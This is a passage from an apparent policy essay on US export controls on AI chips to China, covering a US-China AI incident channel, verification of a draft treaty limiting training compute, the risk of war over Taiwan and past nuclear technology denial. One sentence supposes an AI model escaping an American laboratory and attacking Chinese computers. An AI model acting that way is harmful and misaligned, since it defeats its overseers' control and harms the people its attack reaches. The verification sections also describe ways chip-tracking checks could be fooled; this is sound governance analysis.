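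Days later, during Xi's state visit, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and the White House's written account both list the dialogue, the channel and a further meeting in November.

The accounts differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua kept writing "AI". More importantly, neither government said what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody had explained what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's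 science adviser, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. If an AI model escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, for example, a quick explanation through the channel might persuade Beijing that the attack was not deliberate, but the channel would not prevent the escape itself.

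### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, the day the remote-access rule came into force and three days after BIS filed it. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). News reports differed on what the leaders decided, with some describing "minimum guardrails" for AI and others a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions.

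Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed super intelligence and thought it good "to have at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presented this as an agreement in its headline. It also quotes Trump as saying on the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. He had also been reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

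The account of the military promise comes from Bessent, who described it on television the day after the meeting. He first said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then said more narrowly that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version might not cover a drone choosing a single target, which the first would.

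China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to work together against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions, and it presents human control as Xi's statement, not as something the two leaders agreed on.

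| Claim about Shenzhen | American statements | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| AI should stay under human control | Consistent with Bessent's account | Xi said so |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent said the leaders agreed | Not mentioned |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump said both favoured them, undefined | Not mentioned |

The accounts are compatible, since human control of AI in general would include human control of weapons. The leaders probably discussed the military question without either objecting. But only one government has described the understanding in any detail, so it is weaker than the Lima statement, which both presidents made. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. An officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute would also count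 as "involved", and neither country can inspect the other's command posts to check.

The dialogue's progress is also uncertain. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the November round had not yet taken place and that nobody had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. It is unclear whether the round took place by the end of the month.

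### Cheap agreements and costly ones

Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the leaders holding hands and embracing even though the dispute over chips remained unresolved. The Shenzhen meeting and the November 2023 agreement to talk are good evidence against the strongest claim about trust, that tighter controls make cooperation on AI safety impossible.

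The summit is weaker evidence that the controls did no harm. Officials prepare summits for weeks, and Beijing had only three days to rethink this one. Xi also wanted it to go well because he was hosting a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders and stood to gain tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce. Beijing might still respond when the truce runs out in January 2027. Nobody knows what the two leaders would have agreed if Washington had not just cut off rented chips. China might have offered more, or Trump's dislike of regulation might have kept the result just as small.

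These agreements don't show that the controls create leverage either. Washington doesn't appear to have offered relief from the controls in return for any of them, and China hasn't accepted a limit on its AI development in any of them. Both countries would probably want a warning channel and human control over nuclear weapons even without export controls.

A pause would be a different kind of agreement, because each government would have to stop companies from building models that it believes bring wealth and military strength, and let outsiders check that it had. A government that suspected the other of cheating would stand to lose a great deal by waiting. Talks in which neither country has given anything up can't show whether the controls make such an agreement easier or harder to reach.

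### Offering relief in return for safety

The critic in the online debate proposed that Washington first offer China a framework for regulating frontier AI and impose controls only if China refused, the way Western governments tied sanctions on Russia to its invasion of Ukraine. China would then know what it had to do to end the controls. It is too late to follow that order, but Washington could still announce conditions for lifting the existing controls. Belfield's earlier proposal to sell advanced chips to any country whose regulation passed inspection would be one way to set those conditions.

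At present, there are no conditions China could meet to have the controls lifted. US officials justify them as a way to limit Chinese weapons and surveillance and to protect America's lead, and a Chinese promise to test models more carefully would not address any of those concerns. If Beijing believes that Washington would keep the controls whatever China did, the controls give it no reason to change its behaviour.

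Most specialists who want progress soon would rather keep the two subjects apart. The Center for American Progress urged officials not to let complaints about copying and export controls take over the September talks. It proposed five outcomes, including an emergency line, regular meetings, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" and the publication of research on controlling AI. The governments have since agreed to the first two. A Tsinghua University expert quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* likewise calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow work on problems both countries face. Brookings takes a middle position, listing the connection to chip controls among the questions the dialogue needs to settle.

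Keeping the export controls separate from the AI safety dialogue makes small agreements easier but leaves the leverage unused. The dialogue's place within the trade talks could make the two easier to link, because the officials there already bargain over tariffs and minerals. But it would also expose AI safety to trade disputes, so a quarrel over soybeans could interrupt the exchange of warnings about dangerous models.

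Offering relief from the controls gives Washington leverage only if Beijing wants that relief. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that China hopes to head off new tariffs and export controls, so Washington might win concessions by promising not to add more. Finished chips have proved less attractive to Beijing than many Americans expected. High-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools would probably tempt it more, because the lack of them is holding back the chip industry it is trying to build.

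The most tempting offers are also the hardest to take back. If China breaks its word, Washington can stop renewing a licence or have a data center abroad cut off a Chinese tenant, but it can't recover the knowledge that engineers gain from running an advanced chipmaking tool, and a factory may keep using the tool for years. The reversible offers are less tempting because repeated cutoffs have given Chinese companies good reason not to rely on them.

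A workable trade might therefore start small. China could withhold the weights of models that fail agreed tests for dangerous capabilities, and American companies could accept the same tests, which would meet the state broadcaster's demand for equal rules. In return, Washington could let Chinese companies rent a fixed amount of compute in inspected data centers for several years, and expand the allowance if both sides kept to the terms. This deal would fall well short of a pause, but it would test whether the controls give Washington any leverage to improve safety. Washington can make the offer only while China is short of compute, and that shortage may not last beyond the end of the decade.

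## Could a later agreement cover chips made in China?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want to check that the other was complying. Chips are the easiest thing to check. An engineer can copy a finished model in minutes, but training a large one takes thousands of chips, which fill buildings and use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors who know where the chips are can find out what they are used for. If inspectors don't know where all the chips are, a country could break the limit in a hidden data center while complying in the ones it has declared.

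How many hidden chips would matter depends on the limit. Researchers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of calculations it takes, so

time to reach the limit = limit ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used about three times that much to train its V3 model. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty has to cover every country because catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the limit, and 10,000 would take little more than a day.

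### What one dominant supply chain makes possible

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. Developers are learning to spread training across many sites, so a violator may not need one conspicuous data center. But advanced chips come from very few factories, and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

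Because there are so few suppliers, investigators can learn a lot by comparing the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers with what each data center declares. Even a secret government project will probably have bought its chips from a traceable seller.

Timing a chip's replies can also help to verify its location. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from another machine. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that the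 check also reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

More ambitious designs would have a chip count its own operations, or stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its licence. The US government can order Nvidia to add such features. The Chip Security Act, which Chatham House described in April 2026 as moving through Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. No American law could make Huawei do the same for chips it sells in China.

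### What changes when China makes its own

The controls have moved production out of foreign view by forcing Chinese companies to make their advanced AI chips at home, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. The move is incomplete. Huawei stockpiled foreign dies and memory before the rules took effect, and TSMC made more than three million dies for Chinese AI companies, according to the Institute for Progress. Many "Chinese" chips therefore have a record abroad, but fewer new ones will as Huawei uses up its stock.

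When a chip is wholly Chinese, its designer, its manufacturer and usually its buyer all answer to one government. If Beijing wanted to hide some chips, Huawei could leave them out of its records, and foreign investigators would have no independent records to compare. Washington could also put little trust in features built into Huawei chips to report their location or work. Ansari thinks that even a state could not open and alter thousands of chips one by one, but that it could insert a flaw during design or manufacturing that affected a whole production run. Beijing has the access to do that at Huawei and SMIC.

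Inspectors could still monitor the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world made chips with circuits finer than 14 nanometres, and satellite images can show new ones under construction. Inside a plant, inspectors could count the wafers going in and the finished chips coming out.

The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar without sharing a supply chain. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile plants, where inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failure in the systems that verified this treaty and its successors on long-range weapons. But a box of chips is much easier to smuggle past a gate than a missile. The same study finds that early nuclear safeguards, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly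 missed undeclared ones.

Inspectors could look for an undeclared chip factory by tracing its inputs. SMIC makes Huawei's processors without extreme-ultraviolet scanners, so inspectors who tracked only those machines would miss a factory like SMIC's. Older scanners and high-bandwidth memory are better clues, but they will become less useful as Chinese companies learn to make their own tools and memory, because foreign suppliers' delivery records will no longer show how much China can produce.

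### How the draft treaty would apply to Huawei

The draft limits training by the number of calculations used, regardless of who made the chips. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of existing models may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. By rated speed, 16 H100s equal about 20 of Huawei's Ascend 910C modules. The draft gives Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which equals about 300 H100s by the same measure, as an example of a cluster the rule would cover. At half its rated speed, a single CloudMatrix would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 11 weeks.

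A system of that size would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could locate clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more from their buildings, heat and power lines. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same work, which makes clusters of them slightly easier to detect. To find smaller clusters, investigators would need Huawei's sales records, which are among the records the draft says governments should collect. It suggests that foreign inspectors check samples of such records rather than all of them.

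The clause on production matters most for China. Monitors would follow each chip from the manufacture of its processor and memory to its installation, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is developing its own supply chain but still consider monitoring feasible.

Treaty members could normally buy chips from one another, so China would regain access to Nvidia's chips. Buying chipmaking tools would require the consent of both the United States and China, the two founding members of the treaty's council. The draft is stricter about tools because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a factory could keep making them long after the country it is in had left the treaty.

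The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. Although the rule is the same for both countries, it could keep Huawei years behind Nvidia for as long as the treaty lasted, which Beijing may find hard to accept. But chips would have to be switched off if inspectors could not verify their use, so China would have a strong reason to make Huawei's chips easy to inspect.

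### What could inspectors use now?

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. The last column below is an inference from how each one works.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Would it work on Huawei's chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Ready now | Yes, if Beijing gives access |
| Monitoring electricity and heat | Ready now for rough detection | Yes, partly by satellite |
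| A register of every chip | Near-term | Yes, with checks at the factory |
| Location checks by timing replies | Near-term | Only if Washington trusts the chip's key |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | Only if Washington trusts the design |
| Remote off-switch | Needs research | Only if Beijing agrees to install it |

The methods that depend least on who made the chip are mostly ready, but those that would suit a treaty best are the least developed. Ansari cites estimates that features such as operation counters would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Governments can require these features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, which Ansari expects to stop being true between about 2032 and 2036. Other governments already can't require them in Huawei's chips, because only Beijing can tell Huawei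 what to build.

Inspectors could instead attach monitoring equipment to the outside of the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that record samples of the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure the chips' power use. A data center would declare what it had been computing, and inspectors would rerun parts of that work on secure computers to check whether the results and power use matched. Both countries could examine the devices' design and take random ones apart. Because the devices are separate from the chips, inspectors could add some versions to existing hardware from either country.

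These devices are not ready either. Precise monitoring might need one per chip, or millions in all, and the most thorough data recorders would require changes to the equipment around the chips. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but would leave more room to hide forbidden work. Baker and colleagues also propose relying on interviews, whistleblowers and spies, which governments could use at short notice. A large project involves hundreds of people, any of whom might talk, though a cheating government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely.

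### Whose chips would China trust?

Beijing has its own reasons to distrust built-in controls. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 contained hidden tracking or shutdown features, which Nvidia denied. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* treats the dispute as an early sign that such features could drive buyers to other suppliers. A remote off-switch would be worse from China's point of view, because whoever controlled it could shut down Chinese data centers in a crisis.

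*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that only the US government has to trust a chip feature it designs to enforce its own export rules. An agreement with China would need a feature that both governments trust, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that such devices be open source, open to audit and resistant to tampering even by states. If Congress first requires tracking in American chips for export enforcement, China may be slower to accept similar technology later as a neutral safeguard.

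Chinese-made chips could make an agreement easier for China to accept in one respect. China knows that Huawei's chips contain no American off switch, so it might prefer to let inspectors attach jointly approved sensors to them. Foreign inspectors would raise fears of spying, but Chinese officials could accompany them and limit what they took away, as host countries have done in nuclear inspections.

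### Do the controls put China out of reach?

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips pushes it to develop its own more effectively. Critics conclude from this that the controls will leave China outside any future monitoring system. But China wanted its own chips anyway, and Brookings later noted that in 2026 it still objected to H200 purchases after the United States had approved them. A country with its own chip industry can also still be part of an agreement. The United States has such an industry, and China would need to inspect American data centers just as much as the United States would need to inspect Chinese ones.

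When China makes its own chips, Washington loses the ability to monitor or restrict China's compute without China's consent. MIRI argues that a treaty could work without every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, factories and cloud access could detect and deter outsiders. That is plausible if the outsiders have no chip factories. But if China stayed out, it could supply itself and perhaps sell chips to other countries that had refused to join.

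Supporters of the controls answer that limits on chipmaking tools keep China's unmonitored stock small until an agreement exists. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei's output in 2026 will be at most about 2% of America's, or 160,000 B300-equivalents. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the number of hidden chips, whatever their share of the world's total. If China hid just 1% of that output, it would have about 5,700 H100-equivalents. On the draft's assumptions about speed, they could reach different limits in the following times:

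| Limit on training (FLOP) | Time to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 days |
| 10²⁵ | 3 weeks |
| 10²⁶ | 7 months |
| 10²⁷ | 5½ years |

If tool controls halved the hidden stock, these times would double. That would hardly matter under MIRI's limit, where two days would become four, but it would help a good deal under a limit of 10²⁶, where seven months would become more than a year. The benefit would shrink over time. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so after two years a hidden cluster could do seven months' work in under a month. This is why their draft restricts research as well as chips.

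The controls on finished chips have also made monitoring harder. Smuggled chips probably supply more compute than Huawei will add in 2026, and their buyers have a strong incentive to hide them. Legal sales would have left records, and rented chips would have stayed abroad, where they could be inspected. For a future agreement, the case for limiting chipmaking tools is therefore stronger than the case for refusing to sell or rent chips. But limits on tools only delay China's progress in chipmaking, and inspectors would need some of that time to build and test the sensors.

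## Do the controls make war over Taiwan more or less likely?

Taiwan is a self-governing island that China claims as its territory. Taiwan's factories make nearly all the chips that the United States is trying to keep from China. China says it prefers peaceful unification but has never ruled out force. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025) that Xi Jinping has ordered his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, though this does not mean he has decided to invade.

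A war could cost $10 trillion, or about a tenth of the world's annual output, according to a Bloomberg Economics estimate cited in Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable. AI can make it unstoppable*. It would probably have to turn nuclear to kill a large share of humanity, so the catastrophic risk is roughly

risk = P(China attacks) × P(the United States fights) × P(the war turns into a large nuclear one)

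The political scientist James Fearon discusses the last of these in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares a war between nuclear states to an auction. The side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the danger of nuclear war, so the outcome depends partly on which side cares more. Fearon lists Taiwan among the disputes where both sides might keep raising that danger. Chip controls have little effect on this, but they could change how likely China is to attack and the United States is to fight.

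### What Beijing would gain and lose

Beijing has reason to attack if

p × V − C > W

where p is its chance of success, V is the value it places on taking Taiwan, C is the cost of the war and W is what it expects from waiting. The controls may lower p, C and W. A lower p makes war less attractive, while a lower C or W makes it more attractive.

The best-known argument, which concerns C, is that the controls weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield". Many people believe this shield protects Taiwan because China would lose the island's chips in a war, but the controls have already taken many of those chips away. The Institute for Progress forecasts that China will add about 0.27 million B300-equivalents from foreign factories in 2026 with the controls and some smuggling, compared with about 1.13 million if Nvidia had kept its old share of sales in China. A war that stopped Taiwan's factories would therefore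 deprive China of only about a quarter as much new AI compute as it would have without the controls.

But AI chips are a small part of what China would lose in a war. Three Chinese companies ordered over $35 billion of Nvidia cards in 2026. If China bore a fifth of the $10 trillion in losses, those orders would equal less than 2% of its share. Chinese phone and computer makers still use Taiwanese chips that the AI rules don't cover. The missing AI chips would strongly affect a decision about war only if Chinese leaders thought AI would determine which country held power.

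China could not expect to keep Taiwan's chip factories running after an invasion, because they depend on Dutch lithography scanners, American design software and Japanese chemicals. ASML and TSMC have also reportedly prepared a way to disable the scanners remotely. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) calls the industry a "hollow prize" for an invader.

But China could deny the chips to the United States. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that this might tempt Beijing if it thought it was falling irrevocably behind. Although TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect the United States to depend on Taiwan until at least 2030. An attack would do the most damage to American AI before then, which gives Beijing a reason to act early. A blockade might be enough to cut off the chips, since Taiwan imports almost all its fuel.

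If an attack stopped Taiwan's chip factories, China would still catch up slowly, because American companies would keep the chips they already had. The United States has about 14 million H100-equivalents and China about 2.7 million, if Epoch AI's regional shares and ChinaTalk's totals are roughly right. At their 2026 rate of output, Chinese chipmakers would need about 20 years to close that gap. It would take less time in practice, because their output is growing and old chips wear out, but an attack would mainly stop the American lead from growing.

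### Fighting now for fear of later

A preventive war is one a country starts because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) traces such wars to a commitment problem, in which the side growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The declining country has a 60% chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to it. If that chance later falls to 30%, its rival will need to leave it only 30 − 10 = 20 to avoid a war. Both would be better off than if they fought now if the rival promised the declining country 55 and kept the promise. But the rival would gain by breaking the promise once it was stronger, so the declining country fights now.

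Superintelligence could make this problem much worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a country with superintelligence might become so powerful that nobody could punish it for breaking a treaty. The post puts the chance of this above 50% if only one country develops superintelligence. Its rivals would have to trust its goodwill or act before it became that powerful.

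Fearon disagrees about how much power AI would bring. A country that wanted to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike would have to get an enormous number of things right without testing the whole plan. Even perfect missile defences would not stop bombs that the rival's agents had smuggled into the attacker's cities. If China can still destroy American cities after losing the AI race, fear of losing gives it no good reason to attack.

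Chinese leaders might not share Fearon's confidence. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, likewise think that American AI could provoke an attack just by seeming threatening enough. They add that a rival unsure about American capabilities and intentions would need less reassurance than one convinced the United States was about to dominate it.

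In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of a preventive war over AI to be low in absolute terms. They thought a country was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent another country from gaining one. If so, the danger may come from the United States as much as from China, and controls that held China back could reduce that danger by making an American attack seem unnecessary.

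*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites a war game in which the countries losing a race to superintelligence regularly turned to military conflict. This is weak evidence of what governments would do, because players in a game don't suffer the consequences of war.

### Could slower Chinese AI deter an attack?

The controls might also make China less able to win a war. Its armed forces are building AI into drones, operational planning and battlefield simulations, and a shortage of chips could slow that work. This effect is probably small in the next few years. Many military systems need far less compute than a frontier model, and the armed forces can claim scarce chips before private companies do. A delay of several months in the best Chinese models would matter less in an invasion than ships, missiles and trained crews.

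Clare's suggestion that delaying China's rise could prevent a war is harder to assess, because the controls could make Washington less anxious but also make Beijing less willing to put off a war. A country that expects to overtake its rival has good reason to wait, and China's military position around Taiwan has been improving for years. Controls that make China's future look worse lower W, the value of waiting.

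### Does trade prevent war?

The silicon shield is based on the old idea that countries avoid fighting those they trade with. In the 1990s the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that pairs of countries that depended more on trade with each other had fewer armed disputes. But Katherine Barbieri found that from 1870 to 1938, the most dependent pairs had more armed disputes.

The effect of trade on war is hard to measure because countries that expect to fight may trade less. When Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny allowed for this in 2004, trade no longer appeared to reduce conflict. Oneal, Russett and Håvard Hegre found the effect again in 2010, after accounting differently for countries' size and the distance between them.

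In *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026), two political scientists summarise their own study, which found that trade still deters armed conflict when it involves goods that a country cannot get elsewhere. Russia found other buyers for its oil and gas after invading Ukraine in 2022, but China could not replace ASML as a supplier of chipmaking machines. In their view, China is deterred from attacking Taiwan because it would lose the whole network of suppliers behind TSMC.

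A threat to cut off China's supplies works only while China still receives them. Pham and Scholten argue that the controls use up this threat in peacetime and drive China to replace foreign suppliers, so that a war would hurt it less. They accept that the controls gain time, but think Washington has changed them too often to benefit much from it. They also assume that the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who expects it to peak in the next two or three could reasonably prefer the technological edge from the controls to keeping the threat in reserve.

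This study is more relevant to chips than the older ones, but all this research relies on past disputes, most of them much smaller than a war over Taiwan would be. No past conflict shows whether a shared chip supply chain can keep a nuclear power from taking territory it considers its own.

### The oil embargo of 1941

Critics of the controls often compare them with the American oil embargo on Japan. Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 its troops moved into southern Indochina, and President Roosevelt froze Japanese money in the United States. Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined in. Japan's oil reserves would last about two years at most. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and began its drive towards the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

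Roosevelt may not have intended a complete embargo. The historian Jonathan Utley argues that officials under Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, turned a flexible freeze on Japan's assets into a total one by refusing to release money for oil. If Utley is right, officials can make a restriction much harsher than their leaders planned.

Historians generally think the embargo strongly influenced when the war began but had less to do with why. On July 2, more than three weeks before the freeze, Japanese leaders had already decided to advance south even at the risk of war with the United States. Japan's navy was about 70% as strong as America's in late 1941, and its planners expected American shipbuilding to reduce that to about 30% by 1944. Japan therefore already had a reason to fight sooner rather than later, and the embargo added a deadline.

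According to the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory, as Pham and Scholten summarise it, trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue, and a dependent country that expects to lose its supplies may decide to fight. The theory fits this case because Chinese buyers have seen Washington ban one chip after another, which has probably worsened their expectations of future trade.

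But chips differ from oil in ways that make war less likely. A navy stops when its oil runs out, but chips that China already owns will run for years. Japan could capture oil fields and pump from them, while Taiwan's chip factories would be of little use to China without foreign suppliers. China also gets some restricted chips despite the controls and makes some of its own. Most tellingly, Beijing turned away most of the H200s that Washington approved in 2026, whereas Japan would not have refused American oil in 1941.

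### How China has retaliated

So far China has responded with trade restrictions of its own. In December 2024, the day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, though this was mainly a response to American tariffs.

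In October 2025, shortly after the United States extended the Entity List, China took its boldest step by claiming authority over goods made in other countries if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. China copied this approach from the American controls on foreign-made chips. The November trade deal suspended both the Entity List extension and the Chinese rule.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick saw China's rare-earth controls as a sign of "a growing appetite to escalate", and feared that China would take more drastic steps if its economic leverage faded. The truce a few months later supports a less alarming interpretation, since Beijing got relief from an American rule without using force. As long as mineral controls work that well, China has little reason to risk a war over chips.

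Four years without a war, however, are only weak evidence that the controls haven't made one more likely. If the controls had doubled the yearly chance of war from 1% to 2%, the chance of four peaceful years would have fallen only from 96% to 92%.

### Do chips enter Beijing's calculations?

Most specialists think chips matter far less than politics in Beijing's motives toward Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) argues that Beijing wants the island regardless of any economic benefit. It reports that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on local companies having advanced chips made at foreign factories, including TSMC's. A government planning to seize those factories for their chips would probably not be preparing to do without them.

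Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also call Taiwan's status "fundamentally a political issue", although they worry more about AI. China's weak economy and doubts about its army's readiness give Xi reasons to wait, and he may not believe that human-level AI is close. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick fear that American progress and continued controls could change his mind. Defense Priorities considers chips a weak reason to invade and a weak deterrent, because Beijing might accept enormous losses to prevent Taiwan's permanent separation. None of these assessments draws on direct evidence of what Chinese leaders say about chips in private.

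The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Nvidia's newest AI system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan. If the United States depends on better chips to stay ahead, it has more reason to defend the factories that make them. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that TSMC's investment of about $250 billion in ten US plants could help draw the United States into a war with a nuclear power over interests that matter little to most Americans.

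A stronger American commitment to Taiwan could deter China from attacking, but it would also make any attack more likely to lead to war between the two powers. For example, if there is a 2% chance that China attacks and a 50% chance that the United States then fights, the chance of war between them is 1%. If dependence on Taiwanese chips raises the chance that the United States fights to 80%, the chance of an attack must fall below 1.25% for such a war to become less likely, and nobody can measure these chances that precisely.

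The evidence does not settle whether the controls have made war over Taiwan more or less likely. As long as Beijing treats AI as one important industry among several, the controls probably have little effect either way, because neither the lost chips nor slower progress in military AI would much change a decision about Taiwan. If Chinese leaders came to believe that AI would soon decide who held power, the controls would be more likely to raise the risk of war, because they would leave China with less to lose from fighting and more to fear from waiting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger to the same belief, that whoever first builds human-level AI will gain a lasting and overwhelming advantage.

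## Did denying nuclear and missile technology make the world safer?

Governments refused to share dangerous technology long before AI. The best-documented cases involve nuclear weapons and missiles, and enough time has passed to see whether the targeted countries got the technology anyway and what they did with it.

| What happened | When | What the target later achieved | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
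| The United States stopped sharing atomic research with Britain | 1946 | Bomb test, 1952 | 6 |
| The Soviet Union withdrew nuclear help from China | 1959–60 | Bomb test, 1964 | 4 to 5 |
| Supplier countries tightened nuclear exports, including to Pakistan | 1975–78 | First weapon, about 1990 | 12 to 15 |
| Russia, under American pressure, withheld rocket engine technology from India | 1993 | First successful flight of an Indian engine, 2014 | 20 |

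The last column overstates the delays, because each country would have needed some of those years even with help.

### Britain and China

British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war, and the two governments had agreed to keep cooperating afterwards. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made that illegal. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb, which took five years and nine months. The wartime project had taken about three years, so if American help would have let Britain work that fast, the law delayed the British bomb by a little under three years.

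The delay did little to make anyone safer, since Britain was an ally. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, three years before Britain did, with the help of spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos. The law may have added danger. British leaders hoped that a hydrogen bomb would persuade Washington to share nuclear information again. In October 1957, a reactor making material for the bomb caught fire at Windscale in north-west England and spread radioactive iodine over the countryside, though the reactor's design was hazardous in any case. Washington resumed sharing in 1958.

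The Soviet Union had already helped China with the hardest part of building a bomb by the time it withdrew its support. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) describes how Moscow lent China key parts for two plants between 1958 and 1960, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. One plant was for enriching uranium, which raises the share of the kind that can explode, and the other was for reprocessing used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Making one of these two materials is the hardest step in building a bomb, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). Moscow refused in June 1959 to hand over a promised sample bomb, and recalled its engineers the next summer.

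Chinese engineers named their first bomb 596 after June 1959, when the Soviet Union refused to help them build it. No reliable estimate exists of how long the loss of Soviet help delayed them, but they tested a hydrogen bomb less than three years after their first nuclear test. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, and Soviet officials asked foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. According to Kroenig, China later gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986. A country that has learned to make a technology for itself can pass it on to others without its former supplier's consent.

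### Pakistan and the Khan network

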